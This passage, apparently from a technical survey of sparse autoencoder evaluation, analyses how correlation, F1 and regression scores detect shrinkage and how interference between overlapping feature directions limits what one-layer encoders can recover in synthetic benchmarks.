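On most inputs the feature is absent and a good latent doesn't fire, so a plot of activation against true magnitude has most of its points at the origin and a small cluster further out. If the cluster is far enough from the origin, the correlation is almost always high, because the gap between the two groups accounts for most of the variance. How closely activation tracks magnitude when the feature is present may barely affect the correlation.

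An extreme case is a latent that fires exactly when its feature is active, but always at the same level. It detects perfectly and carries no information about strength. If the feature is active on a share $p$ of inputs, with mean strength $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ on those inputs, the latent's correlation over all inputs is

$$r=\sqrt{\frac{(1-p)\,\mu^2}{s^2+(1-p)\,\mu^2}}\qquad(\mu>0).$$

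For strengths like those in SynthSAEBench (mean 4.5, standard deviation 0.5) and a feature active on 1% of inputs, this correlation is 0.994. With the uniform strengths of Barin-Pacela and colleagues and a feature active on 10% of inputs, the same detector would get 0.85. In the data of O'Neill and colleagues it would get zero, because they draw strengths from a standard normal distribution, so the positive and negative occurrences cancel. Code MCCs from different data sets therefore can't be compared unless the data sets have similar strength distributions.

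Signed feature strengths also limit the correlation. A ReLU latent can't go below zero, so if it is zero when the feature is absent, it can track only the feature's positive values or only its negative ones. With three of 16 features active on each input, as in O'Neill and colleagues' main experiments, such a latent's correlation can be at most about 0.73. A second latent could cover the other sign, but one-to-one matching would pair only one of the two with the feature. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explores designs in which one latent can represent both signs.

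Because of the zeros, noise in the latent's strength also has little effect on the correlation over all inputs. If the constant latent in the benchmark-like case instead had activations that varied as much as the true strengths but independently of them, its F1 would still be 1 and its correlation would be 0.988.

Computing the correlation a second time, using only the inputs on which the feature is active, fixes this. The latent with random strengths then scores zero, and the constant one has no defined correlation because its activation doesn't vary. This second score can also reveal a failure described in *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, where a latent for a general feature sometimes fires weakly, rather than not at all, when a related feature is also active. F1 doesn't detect this failure because it counts weak and strong firings equally as hits.

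If the latent doesn't fire when the feature is active, an experimenter can keep that input as a zero or drop it. Keeping the zeros makes the score reflect both detection and strength, while dropping them isolates strength. Either is fine if the experimenter states which was used. There may be few active inputs. With 250, the standard error is about 0.06 for a correlation near zero.

A low correlation can also be acceptable, because the errors may still be small relative to the feature's strength. If the true strengths have a mean of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the latent adds independent noise with the same standard deviation, the correlation while active is only 0.71, but the typical error is about a ninth of the strength. It therefore helps to report the average size of the error as well.

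### Shrinkage

The most familiar error of scale comes from the L1 penalty. Take a single feature of strength $g$, with a correct decoder direction of unit length, and let the latent output $a$. The loss is

$$(g-a)^2+\lambda a,$$

which is smallest at $a=g-\lambda/2$, or at zero if that is negative. With $g=1$ and $\lambda=1$ the best output is one half, as *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* illustrates. The decoder is perfect and exact reconstruction is possible, but the loss rewards a smaller activation. This is called shrinkage.

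Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, point out that the L1 penalty reduces each activation by a constant amount. At $\lambda=1$ this amount is 0.5, so an occurrence of strength 4 loses an eighth, one of strength 1 loses half, and one of strength 0.4 disappears and becomes a missed firing. The reduction doesn't depend on how often the feature occurs.

The natural test is to regress activation on true strength over the inputs where the feature is active, $f_j\approx\alpha+\beta c_i$. If a latent's activation is half the true strength, the slope $\beta$ is 0.5 and the intercept $\alpha$ is zero. If the activation is instead too low by a constant $\lambda/2$, the slope is 1 and the intercept is $-\lambda/2$, as long as the latent still fires on every occurrence. The slope alone would therefore miss the textbook form of shrinkage, which a ReLU encoder can produce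 exactly by lowering its bias. The intercept distinguishes constant from proportional loss when the regression uses only active inputs. Over all inputs, the slope can be nearly the same for both. With a mean strength of 4.5, it is about 0.89 whether the latent loses 0.5 each time or a ninth of the strength each time.

A slope below 1 can also arise without a penalty. Wright and Sharkey distinguish shrinkage from regression dilution, the tendency of a fitted coefficient to fall when its input is noisy. Suppose interference adds noise to the encoder's reading of the feature, with the same standard deviation as the feature's true strength, and the other latents account for their own features. The estimate with the smallest squared error then moves only half as far from the mean as the noisy reading does. Its slope against the true strength is 0.5, but its average is correct. Comparing the latent's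 mean activation with the feature's mean strength distinguishes this case from a latent that is too weak throughout.

The newer architectures remove the penalty on size in different ways. A gated autoencoder computes two quantities for each latent,

$$\tilde f(x)=\mathbf{1}\big[W_{\text{gate}}(x-b_{\text{dec}})+b_{\text{gate}}>0\big]\odot\operatorname{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{mag}}(x-b_{\text{dec}})+b_{\text{mag}}\big),$$

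where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The left-hand factor decides whether the latent fires and the right-hand one how strongly. The L1 penalty falls only on the positive part of the gate's values. An extra loss term asks those same values to reconstruct the input through a frozen copy of the decoder, so that the gate learns to detect features. The two sets of weights share their directions and differ only in a scale for each latent, which makes the gated encoder equivalent to a JumpReLU encoder. JumpReLU and TopK autoencoders, as usually trained, have no penalty on size in the first place.

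### Measurements of shrinkage

In a language model, researchers have to measure shrinkage through the reconstruction. Wright and Sharkey trained L1 autoencoders on each layer of the small language model Pythia-70m and measured the ratio of the reconstruction's length to the input's. The ratio averaged between 0.84 and 0.89 in the first five layers and 0.995 in the last. When they froze the encoder and retrained the decoder and a scale for each latent without the L1 penalty, reconstruction error fell by about 9%. The scale factors had a correlation of 0.79 with the logarithm of the feature's frequency. The one-feature calculation predicts no such relationship, so at best it explains only part of the shrinkage.

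A reconstruction's length is a rough guide to shrinkage, because an imperfect reconstruction is shorter than its input even without shrinkage. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* uses a better measure, $\gamma$, which is the number to divide the reconstructions by to minimise squared error. It is 1 when there is no overall bias. Gated autoencoders had a $\gamma$ of about 1, while for L1 autoencoders it was below 1 and fell further as the penalty grew. Correcting only the sizes of a trained L1 autoencoder's activations gave a small part of the improvement from gating, so the penalty had probably also harmed the directions.

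Another test, from *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, keeps the decoder and the set of firing latents fixed and searches for the activations that best reconstruct each input. This refit tended to raise the activations of ReLU autoencoders but not those of TopK autoencoders.

Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, repeated the refit on synthetic data. A small network compressed 32 features into eight dimensions. Each feature was active with probability 0.05, at a strength drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the network learned to represent 22 of them well and dropped the rest. Bal then trained autoencoders with 128 latents on the compressed vectors and compared an L1 and a TopK version, each with about four latents firing per input. On 5,000 held-out vectors the refit gave:

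| | Mean change in activation | Reduction in reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | +22.5% | 91.2% |
| TopK | −0.05% | 64.8% |

The L1 row clearly shows shrinkage. In the TopK row, the refit removes nearly two thirds of the error, so it must have changed many activations substantially. The increases and decreases cancel in the average, which makes the row easy to misread as showing correct activations. Bal attributes these activation errors to training that stops short of an exact solution.

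The refitted values, however, differ from the planted strengths. On a typical input, only about one of the 22 well-represented features is active but four latents fire, so the refit divides the signal among latents that mostly should not have fired. Bal knew the true strengths and could have regressed the activations on them directly.

In *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026) planted 1,024 directions in 256 dimensions, with 16 active on each input, and in one version gave all the directions a large shared component. They divided the average absolute size of the reconstruction's coordinates by that of the input's. A TopK autoencoder with an L0 of 16 had a ratio of 0.996, which suggests almost no shrinkage, even though 97.7% of its latents were dead and it explained only 47% of the variance. The surviving latents could reproduce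 the overall size of the input without correctly reflecting the strength of any particular feature.

On Pythia-70M, Chaudhry and colleagues found a loss of up to about 25% with a plain L1 penalty. Their design, which weakens the penalty for latents that are often active and adds a penalty on squared activations, is meant to eliminate shrinkage. At an L0 of about 128, its ratio of overall sizes was 0.876, compared with 0.954 for TopK. The design's poorer reconstruction probably explains some of that gap, so the ratio is a weak substitute for a regression on each matched pair.

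The table lists the errors each score detects when that error occurs alone. Both scores restricted to active inputs count missed occurrences as zeros.

| | False firings | Missed firings | Noisy strength | Strength halved | Constant subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | Yes, faint or strong | Yes | No | No | Only if weak occurrences vanish |
| Correlation, all inputs | Mainly strong ones | Yes, mainly of strong occurrences | Weakly, if true strengths vary little | No | Barely |
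| Correlation, feature active | No | Yes | Yes | No | Only if weak occurrences vanish |
| Slope, feature active | No | Usually | No | Yes | No, but the intercept does |

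## How interference makes a latent misfire when its decoder direction is right

Even when a latent's decoder direction is exactly right, its encoder receives only the input vector, in which the contributions of all active features are added together. The easiest case to analyse is a latent whose encoder weights also equal the planted direction.

Give latent $j$ the weights $w_j=d_j$ and a threshold $\theta$. Its reading of the input is the dot product

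$$d_j\cdot(x-b)=c_j+I_j,\qquad I_j=\sum_{i\neq j}c_i\,(d_i\cdot d_j),$$

and it fires when $c_j+I_j-\theta>0$. The feature's own strength comes through exactly, because $d_j$ has unit length. Every other active feature adds its strength times the cosine between the two directions, and the sum of these terms is the interference $I_j$. In a ReLU autoencoder the encoder bias plays the part of $-\theta$, and a TopK latent's effective threshold changes from input to input with the readings of its competitors.

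Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, derive the same expression for a general readout. They call a term positive interference if it inflates the reading and negative interference if it deflates it. The effect on firing depends on the sign and on whether the latent's own feature is present:

| | Feature active | Feature inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Positive interference | Reading too high, latent still fires | False alarm if $I_j>\theta$ |
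| Negative interference | Miss if $c_j+I_j\le\theta$ | Reading below zero, latent stays silent |

Both errors can occur in the two-dimensional example with $d_2=(0,1)$ and $d_3=(0.6,0.8)$, if we add a fourth direction $d_4=(0.6,-0.8)$. When feature 3 is active alone at strength 1, latent 2 reads 0.8. When features 2 and 4 are both active at strength 1, latent 2 reads $1-0.8=0.2$. Latent 2 should fire only on the second input, but no threshold can achieve this, because it would have to be at least 0.8 and also below 0.2.

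Negative overlap does much less harm than positive overlap when features are rare, because it causes errors only when both features are active together. In the extreme case, two features share a single dimension with $d_1=1$ and $d_2=-1$, so the input is $c_1-c_2$. With a threshold of zero, latent 1 never fires when feature 1 is inactive, and it misses feature 1 only when feature 2 is active at least as strongly. If each feature is active on 1% of inputs, independently and with the same distribution of strengths, latent 1 has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.995. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) shows that when two features share one dimension, a ReLU readout recovers nearly all the variance of both as they become rarer, while any linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

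A 768-dimensional space can hold at most 1,536 features with no positive overlap between any two, arranged as 768 mutually perpendicular pairs of opposite directions. SynthSAEBench has 16,384 planted features in 768 dimensions, so most of them must have positive overlap with many others.

### The size of the interference

With thousands of features, interference is a sum of many small terms of either sign. For directions drawn at random, the cosine between two of them has mean zero and variance $1/n$. The variances of the separate terms add, so

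$$\operatorname{Var}(I_j)\approx\frac1n\sum_{i\ne j}c_i^2\approx\frac{\|x-b\|^2}{n}.$$

Vompa (2026) derives the middle expression in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* while bounding the error of this kind of readout. The last step holds because the directions are nearly orthogonal, so the squared length of the sum is close to the sum of the squared strengths.

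Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the benchmark's inputs a mean length of 28, so the standard deviation of the interference is about $28/\sqrt{768}$, or 1.01. The other published settings are consistent with this. An average of 34 active features with mean strengths between 4 and 5 gives a standard deviation between 0.84 and 1.05, and the value is towards the upper end of that range because the more frequent features are stronger.

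Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also ran 100 steps of an optimiser that pushes the directions apart, but this can't have changed the estimate much. The average squared cosine between 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions can't be more than about 5% below the random value of 1/768. The optimiser can remove a few unusually large overlaps, but the number of features and dimensions almost fixes the total.

Treating the interference as normally distributed is reasonable because about 34 terms contribute and none dominates. Even a direction's nearest neighbour, at the typical cosine of 0.15, contributes only 0.75 when active at strength 5. Vompa compared a normal approximation of this kind with simulations of 40,000 trials per setting and found that the two converged as failures became rare.

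### What a single threshold can achieve

These figures allow a rough estimate of how well a latent with exactly the right direction could detect one of the benchmark's rarest features. This is a calculation from the published settings and not a result that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report. It assumes that the interference is normal with a standard deviation of 1 on every input, that the encoder weights equal the decoder direction, and that the feature always has strength 4 when active. The latent then reads around 0 when the feature is absent and around 4 when it is present, with the same spread in both cases. If $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable, then

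$$R=\Phi(4-\theta),\qquad a=1-\Phi(\theta),$$

where $R$ is the recall and $a$ is the false-alarm rate. The feature is active on 0.05% of inputs, or 50 in every 100,000.

| Threshold | Hits | False alarms | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49 | 2,274 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 42 | 135 | 0.84 | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| 3.7 | 31 | 11 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 25 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.64 |

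The best F1 at any threshold is about 0.67, although the decoder cosine is 1. The two groups are four standard deviations apart, so a threshold of 2 classifies 98% of each group correctly. But the feature is so rare that false alarms on the other 2% of inactive inputs far outnumber the hits. The threshold has to rise until false alarms are about as rare as the feature itself. At that point it is close to the feature's typical strength, so the latent misses many real occurrences.

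With the same interference, a common feature, active on 40% of inputs at strength 5, still gets an F1 of 0.99 at a threshold of 2.5.

In an autoencoder with 4,096 exactly correct directions and every threshold at 2, about 93 latents would fire falsely on a typical input. At a threshold of 3, five or six would, and at 4 there would be about one false firing per eight inputs.

If the feature's strength varies with a standard deviation of 0.5, the best F1 falls by only about 0.01. The estimate is more sensitive to the assumption that interference is equally large on every input. The benchmark's input lengths have a standard deviation of 5, and longer inputs carry more interference. At a threshold of 4, the false-alarm rate is about ten times as high on an input of length 33 as on one of length 28. If the lengths are normally distributed, the average false-alarm rate at this threshold rises about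 sevenfold, precision drops from 0.89 to about 0.52, and the best F1 at any threshold is only about 0.5. The table is therefore optimistic for this encoder, because a fixed threshold doesn't rise for inputs with more interference.

The number of dimensions also has a large effect. Doubling it to 1,536 while keeping the inputs the same length reduces the standard deviation of the interference to about 0.71 and raises the best F1 in the simple version of the calculation to 0.95. With 256 dimensions, the standard deviation is about 1.7 and the best F1 is 0.15.

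In a sufficiently crowded space, a threshold may hardly help. A bias lets a latent set its threshold above zero. O'Neill and colleagues left the bias out of their main experiments, then tested adding it back. For the ordinary autoencoder, this made no significant difference to L0, reconstruction or the code MCC. With three features active at once in only eight dimensions, the interference has a standard deviation of about 0.6. The features' normally distributed strengths are often smaller than that, so no threshold separates presence from absence well.

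### Encoder weights that differ from the true direction

The encoder weights need not equal the planted direction, and other weights can detect the feature better. Consider only $d_2=(0,1)$ and $d_3=(0.6,0.8)$ from the small example. The weights $w=(-\tfrac43,1)$ give a reading of 1 for feature 2 at strength 1 and 0 for feature 3 at any strength. They detect feature 2 perfectly, even though their cosine with $d_2$ is only 0.6. If $d_1=(1,0)$ is also in use, feature 1 lowers latent 2's reading, which it did not do with $w=d_2$, so latent 2 will sometimes fail to fire when features 1 and 2 are active together. If that combination is rare, removing every false alarm from feature 3 is worth these misses.

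Garg and colleagues make the same point with a pair of features for "cat" and "happy". Accurate reading requires each readout direction to be nearly perpendicular to the *other* features' directions, but the feature directions themselves may overlap. They also construct large sets of features that can all be read accurately, even though each feature's direction is nearly perpendicular to the weights that read it. This construction needs long vectors. If all the vectors have lengths close to 1, each feature's direction has to agree closely with the direction of its readout weights. Still, a low cosine between a latent's encoder weights and its decoder direction isn't by itself evidence that the encoder is wrong.

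The weights can't be perpendicular to 16,383 other directions in 768 dimensions, so they have to be closest to perpendicular to the features that cause the most interference. Suppose the 100 most frequent features supply a quarter of the squared length of a typical input. Unit-length weights perpendicular to all 100 remove a quarter of the interference variance and reduce the standard deviation from 1 to 0.87. They also lose the part of $d_j$ that lies along those 100 directions, but this lowers the reading of the latent's own feature by only 7%, from 4 to 3.73. The best F1 for the rare feature in the table would rise from 0.67 to about 0.75.

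Results from the benchmark's supervised probes, which are also linear maps with a threshold, suggest that the gain is real. The probes averaged an F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features, which are active on about 0.6% of inputs on average, at strengths around 4.9. For a feature with those values, an encoder with weights equal to the true direction would reach a best F1 of about 0.94, or 0.90 after allowing for the spread in input lengths. This comparison is rough, but it probably understates the probes' advantage, because most of the 4,096 features are rarer than the average and would be harder for that encoder.

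Part of the probes' advantage may come from features that occur together. For example, a probe for a child feature can give some weight to the parent's direction and so use the parent's absence as evidence against the child. An autoencoder's encoder can do the same, but the latent then responds partly to something other than its own feature.

In a language model, the overlaps may depend on which features occur together. Vompa's example is "Christmas" and "December", which could have similar directions. When both are present, each raises the other's reading and makes a miss less likely. On a text about Christmas in July, the Christmas latent doesn't get this boost, and the December latent may fire falsely. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) shows that if features are correlated strongly enough, a network can arrange them so that interference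 on the inactive ones vanishes. When the correlations only roughly meet this condition, some interference remains and can cause false alarms. The normal estimate suits the benchmark because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso drew its directions without regard to which features occur together, but it may be inaccurate for features whose directions a network has learned.

### Five features in four dimensions

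Sometimes no choice of weights is good enough, even though the input determines exactly which features are active. Take the four coordinate directions in four dimensions, $e_1=(1,0,0,0)$ to $e_4=(0,0,0,1)$, and add a fifth feature with direction

$$d_5=(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12),$$

which also has unit length. At most two features are active on any input.

Any four of these five directions are linearly independent. The four coordinate directions clearly are, and if $d_5$ replaces one of them, it supplies the missing coordinate. So two different codes with at most two active features each cannot produce the same input. If they did, their difference would give a combination of at most four directions that adds up to zero, which independence rules out. Barin-Pacela and colleagues state the general condition that every set of $2k$ directions must be independent when up to $k$ features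 are active.

Consider seven inputs. In one, only feature 5 is active, at strength 2, which gives $(1,1,1,1)$. In each of the other six, a different pair of coordinate features is active, each at strength 2, which gives $(2,2,0,0)$, $(2,0,2,0)$ and so on. Latent 5 should fire only on $(1,1,1,1)$.

The six two-feature inputs form three complementary pairs, such as $(2,2,0,0)$ and $(0,0,2,2)$, and the average of each pair is $(1,1,1,1)$. For any weights $w$, a linear reading therefore satisfies

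$$w\cdot(1,1,1,1)=\tfrac12\big[w\cdot(2,2,0,0)+w\cdot(0,0,2,2)\big],$$

and the same holds for the other two pairs. If the reading on the left is above the threshold, at least one of the two readings on the right must be above it as well, because two numbers can't both be smaller than their average. A latent that detects feature 5 here has to fire falsely on at least one input from each pair, which makes at least three false alarms. If the seven inputs are equally frequent, its precision is at most 0.25 at full recall, and its F1 is at most 0.40. The only other option is never to fire on $(1,1,1,1)$ and to miss feature 5 every time it is active alone at this strength.

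The weights $(1,0,0,0)$ with a threshold of 0.5 reach this limit, firing on $(1,1,1,1)$ and on the three inputs that contain feature 1. The true direction does worse. With $w=d_5$, the reading is 2 on all seven inputs, so the latent must fire on all of them or none, and its precision at full recall is 1/7.

Adding a bias doesn't help, because it only moves the threshold. Replacing the ReLU with another increasing function doesn't help either, because it keeps the inputs in the same order. Garg and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Barin-Pacela and colleagues explain the underlying problem geometrically, showing that a flat boundary between the presence and absence of a feature may not stay flat when the input has fewer dimensions than the features it represents.

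The directions in the example overlap much more than those in the benchmark, since $d_5$ has a cosine of 0.5 with every other direction. Interference in the benchmark could still be large. If the 33 features with the largest positive overlaps with some $d_j$ were all active at strength 4.5, the interference on latent $j$ would be about 17, four times the strength of the rare feature in the table. But random draws from 16,384 features almost never produce that combination. The linear probes' high scores also suggest that inputs that no weights could handle are uncommon in the benchmark, at least for the more frequent features.

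### TopK on the same example

The argument about averages applies to any latent with a fixed threshold, including ReLU and JumpReLU latents, but not to TopK latents. A TopK latent can have the same reading on two inputs and fire on only one of them, because whether it fires also depends on the other latents' readings.

With $k=2$ and encoder weights equal to the planted directions, TopK can still select the wrong latents. On the input $(2,2.1,0,0)$, features 1 and 2 are active, and the five latents have values 2, 2.1, 0, 0 and 2.05 before TopK. TopK keeps latents 2 and 5, so it misses feature 1 and falsely detects feature 5. Support precision and support recall are both 0.5, even though the dictionary is perfect and the right number of latents fire. Latent 5's value is the average of the two active strengths, which is always larger than the smaller one when they differ. This encoder therefore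 misses the weaker feature on every input with two active coordinate features of unequal strength, however large the difference.

Different encoder weights help TopK more than they help a fixed threshold. Let latents 1 to 4 each read how far their own coordinate exceeds the average of all four coordinates, and let latent 5 read a fifth of that average. As in Vompa's version of TopK, a ReLU follows the selection, so only positive readings count as firing. On $(2,2,0,0)$, latents 1 and 2 read 1 and latent 5 reads 0.2, so TopK keeps latents 1 and 2. On $(1,1,1,1)$, latents 1 to 4 read 0 and latent 5 reads 0.2, so latent 5 fires alone. This encoder gets all seven inputs right, even though latent 5 has the same reading on all of them.

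It fails when two coordinate features have very different strengths. On $(0.5,2,0,0)$ the average is 0.625, so latent 1's value is below zero and latent 5 fires instead. No choice of weights and biases can avoid every failure of this kind. To be right at every ratio of strengths, latent 1 would need a higher value than latent 5 even when feature 1 is extremely weak beside feature 2, 3 or 4, and also when feature 1 is strong and its partner is extremely weak. Averaging these four cases shows that latent 1's value would be at least as high as latent 5's on an input where only feature 5 is active. The same holds for latents 2, 3 and 4, so none of the other four latents would have a lower value than latent 5 on an input where latent 5 should fire.

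Matching Pursuit, which picks one latent at a time, handles the unequal pairs correctly when it uses the planted directions. On $(2,2.1,0,0)$ it first picks latent 2, which has the highest reading. Subtracting $2.1\,e_2$ from the input leaves $(2,0,0,0)$. Latent 1's reading is still 2, but latent 5's has fallen from 2.05 to 1, because more than half of it was interference from feature 2. Matching Pursuit therefore picks latent 1 second, so it finds both active features.

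## When a single encoder pass can recover the active set

Unlike Matching Pursuit, a one-pass encoder has to pick every latent from the original readings. Makhzani and Frey (2013), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, treat this single pick as the first step of an iterative algorithm. If the columns of $W$ are the planted directions, $c$ is the list of true strengths and there is no constant offset, the readings are

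$$W^\top x=c+Hc,\qquad H=W^\top W-I.$$

The entries of $H$ are the cosines between different directions, so $Hc$ is the interference on all the latents. If the directions are orthogonal, $H$ is zero and the $k$ largest readings belong to the $k$ active features. Otherwise the algorithm fits strengths to the latents it has picked, corrects the readings and picks again. A one-pass encoder stops after the first pick, so it succeeds only when the interference is too small to change which latents it picks.

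### A guarantee from small overlaps

Suppose the dictionary has coherence $\mu$, meaning that $\mu$ is the largest absolute cosine between any two distinct planted directions. Suppose also that at most $k$ features are active on any input, with strengths between $c_{\min}$ and $c_{\max}$, and that each latent's encoder weights equal its planted direction.

If a latent's feature is inactive, up to $k$ other features interfere with it, and each adds at most $\mu c_{\max}$. Its reading is therefore at most $k\mu c_{\max}$. If its feature is active, at most $k-1$ others interfere, so its reading is at least $c_{\min}-(k-1)\mu c_{\max}$. One threshold separates the two cases whenever the lowest active reading is above the highest inactive one:

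$$c_{\min}-(k-1)\mu c_{\max}>k\mu c_{\max}\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad c_{\min}>(2k-1)\,\mu\,c_{\max}.$$

Under this condition, every latent fires exactly when its planted feature is active, on every permitted input. A TopK encoder given the number of active features also recovers the active set, since the active features have the largest readings.

With $\mu=0.15$ and equal strengths, $2k-1$ has to be below 6.7, so the guarantee covers at most three active features, while SynthSAEBench has 34 on average. The 0.15 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report is an average over nearest neighbours, but the coherence depends on the closest pair. Among 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions, that pair would have a cosine of about 0.21, which reduces the guarantee to two features. The optimiser that pushed the directions apart may have lowered this cosine slightly.

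No arrangement of the directions could extend the guarantee to 34 active features, because that would require the largest cosine to be below 1/67, or about 0.015. The average squared cosine is almost fixed at 1/768, so the largest cosine is at least 0.035 and the guarantee can cover at most 14 active features.

The condition also fails, even with one active feature, if feature strengths can be arbitrarily close to zero, as in the data of Barin-Pacela and colleagues. A strong feature can then raise an overlapping latent's reading above that of a weak feature's own latent.

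The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Some dictionaries allow more active features than it guarantees, but others don't. For the five features in four dimensions discussed earlier, $\mu$ is 0.5, and the condition guarantees recovery with only one active feature. With two active, no combination of weights and threshold detected feature 5 correctly.

### Typical inputs

The guarantee has to allow for the worst possible set of active features, where every overlap is as large as possible and all the features push a reading the same way. For 34 features of equal strength and $\mu=0.15$, the interference could reach $34\times0.15=5.1$ times the strength of one feature. With random directions in 768 dimensions, its standard deviation is only $\sqrt{34/768}=0.21$ times that strength, because most cosines are much smaller than 0.15 and positive and negative contributions largely cancel. The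 typical total therefore grows with $\sqrt{k}$ rather than in proportion to $k$, as it does in the worst case.

Vompa turns this cancellation into a guarantee. Choose the active features first, with strengths of at most 1, and then draw all the directions at random without regard to that choice. The probability that a given latent's interference reaches $\varepsilon$ is at most $2\exp(-n\varepsilon^2/2k)$. Adding up this bound over all $N$ features shows that every latent's interference stays below $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if

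$$n\ge\frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2N}{\delta}.$$

When all active strengths are 1, setting $\varepsilon=0.5$ puts every active reading above 0.5 and every inactive one below it. The number of dimensions now needs to grow only with $k$, not $k^2$.

The difference arises because the coherence guarantee must hold even when an opponent who knows the dictionary picks the most damaging set of features, while Vompa's result covers only sets that don't depend on the directions. Vompa's result still applies to most inputs for most fixed dictionaries. For example, if 1% of all combinations of dictionary and active set fail, at most 10% of dictionaries can fail on more than 10% of active sets.

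For the benchmark's 16,384 features with 34 active at equal strength, this formula requires about 4,080 dimensions for a 99% success rate. The benchmark has 768, which is enough for six active features under the formula. So Vompa's guarantee doesn't cover the benchmark either, but it counts an input as a failure if even one of the 16,384 latents is wrong.

The benchmark's supervised probes show that a linear map with a threshold can do much better than either guarantee implies. Their mean accuracy of 0.9998 means the 4,096 probes together make about one error per input, with about 25 of their features active. The probes' weights can differ from the planted directions, which neither guarantee allows.

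### Exact strengths are out of reach

O'Neill and colleagues prove an impossibility result that seems to conflict with this. Suppose there are $N$ features in fewer than $N$ dimensions, up to $k\ge2$ of them may be active at once, and their directions allow per-input inference to recover every permitted code exactly. Then no encoder made of one linear map and a ReLU can recover them all. They call this shortfall the *amortisation gap*. Amortised inference means training one fixed function to produce all the codes instead of solving a new problem for each input.

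The proof compares the outputs the encoder must give with those a linear map through $n$ dimensions can produce. Ignoring biases for now, let $g_{ij}=w_i\cdot d_j$ be the reading of latent $i$ when only feature $j$ is active, at strength 1.

1. When only feature $i$ is active at strength 1, latent $i$ must output 1. Therefore $g_{ii}=1$.
2. When features $i$ and $j$ are both active at strength 1, latent $i$ must still output 1. But its reading is now $g_{ii}+g_{ij}=1+g_{ij}$, so $g_{ij}=0$.
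3. The same holds for every pair, so the $N\times N$ matrix of all the $g_{ij}$ is the identity matrix. Its rank, the number of independent rows, is $N$.
4. That matrix is also the product of the encoder weights, an $N\times n$ matrix, and the planted directions, an $n\times N$ matrix. Its rank can't exceed $n$, which is smaller than $N$.

Steps 3 and 4 contradict each other, so the encoder must get at least one permitted code wrong. In the example of five features in four dimensions, latent 1's weights would have to be perpendicular to the other four features' directions. Those four directions span the whole space, so the weights would have to be zero, and latent 1 could not respond to its own feature.

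O'Neill and colleagues note that the theorem extends to encoders with biases. A bias adds the same amount to latent $i$'s reading in steps 1 and 2, so it can't cancel a contribution from feature $j$. The argument also works for JumpReLU and TopK, because both leave the readings they keep unchanged.

However, the theorem concerns the exact strength of every active feature on every permitted input. An encoder can fail this test and still fire perfectly. Take five unit vectors in four dimensions, spread out so evenly that every pair has a cosine of $-1/4$. Let at most two features be active, at strength 1, and let the encoder weights equal the planted directions:

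| | No other feature active | One other active | Two others active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent's own feature active | 1 | 0.75 | – |
| Latent's own feature inactive | – | −0.25 | −0.5 |

With a threshold of zero, every latent fires exactly when its feature is active, so firing F1 and exact recovery of the support are both 1. The activations still underestimate the strengths by a quarter whenever a second feature is active. If the strengths vary, there are still no false alarms, and a latent misses its feature only when the other active feature is at least four times as strong. The earlier five-feature example has the same number of dimensions and active features, but encoders with fixed thresholds cannot recover even the support in that example.

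The theorem also puts no lower limit on the size or frequency of the errors. O'Neill and colleagues write in their abstract that an SAE encoder is "inherently insufficient for accurate sparse inference", which is a stronger claim than they prove unless "accurate" means exact on every input.

### Positive results for one-layer autoencoders

Earlier theorems showed that one-layer encoders can recover the active set, but their assumptions limit how far the results apply to firing scores. Every theorem assumes that each latent's encoder weights are equal to or close to its planted direction.

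Arpit, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *On Optimality Conditions for Auto-Encoder Signal Recovery*, study features that are independently active with non-negative, bounded strengths. Their result for continuous strengths bounds the probability that a ReLU encoder's average absolute error across all latents exceeds a chosen tolerance. The bound favours unit-length weights with small overlaps. As printed, it can't hold in general. With thousands of nearly orthogonal random directions and a tolerance of zero, it puts the probability of exact recovery close to 1, even though the interference is almost never exactly zero.

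Even a correct bound on average error would show little about firing, because most strengths are zero and an encoder that never fires therefore has a small average error. Arpit and colleagues also set the bias to subtract the latent's average interference. If many features contribute, the interference exceeds its average about half the time, so a latent with this bias fires on about half the inputs that lack its feature. Its activations may be close to the true strengths on average, but its firing precision is close to zero if the feature is rare.

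Rangamani, Mukherjee and colleagues (2017) prove in *Sparse coding and autoencoders* that a ReLU layer recovers the active set with high probability when the active features' strengths lie between a positive minimum and a maximum. The number of active features $k$ may grow with the dictionary size, but the coherence $\mu$ has to shrink faster than $1/k$. If $m$ is the mean strength and $\delta$ is the largest distance between a latent's weights and its planted direction, the bias they use lowers every reading by $2mk(\delta+\mu)$.

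These assumptions are close to those of the coherence guarantee, and they often make success certain rather than just probable. In their simulations, Rangamani and colleagues draw strengths uniformly between 1 and 10, so the mean is 5.5 and the theorem's bias is $11k(\delta+\mu)$. The interference on an inactive latent is at most $10k(\delta+\mu)$, which is less than the bias, so no latent can fire falsely on any permitted input. The theorem's other conditions rule out misses.

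The simulations are a mild test. They have between 256 and 4,096 features in 100 dimensions, but no more than about two are active at once. Rangamani and colleagues also set the bias to $0.3\,mk(\delta+\mu)$, which is 0.15 times the theorem's value, so that the layer would recover a large fraction of the active features.

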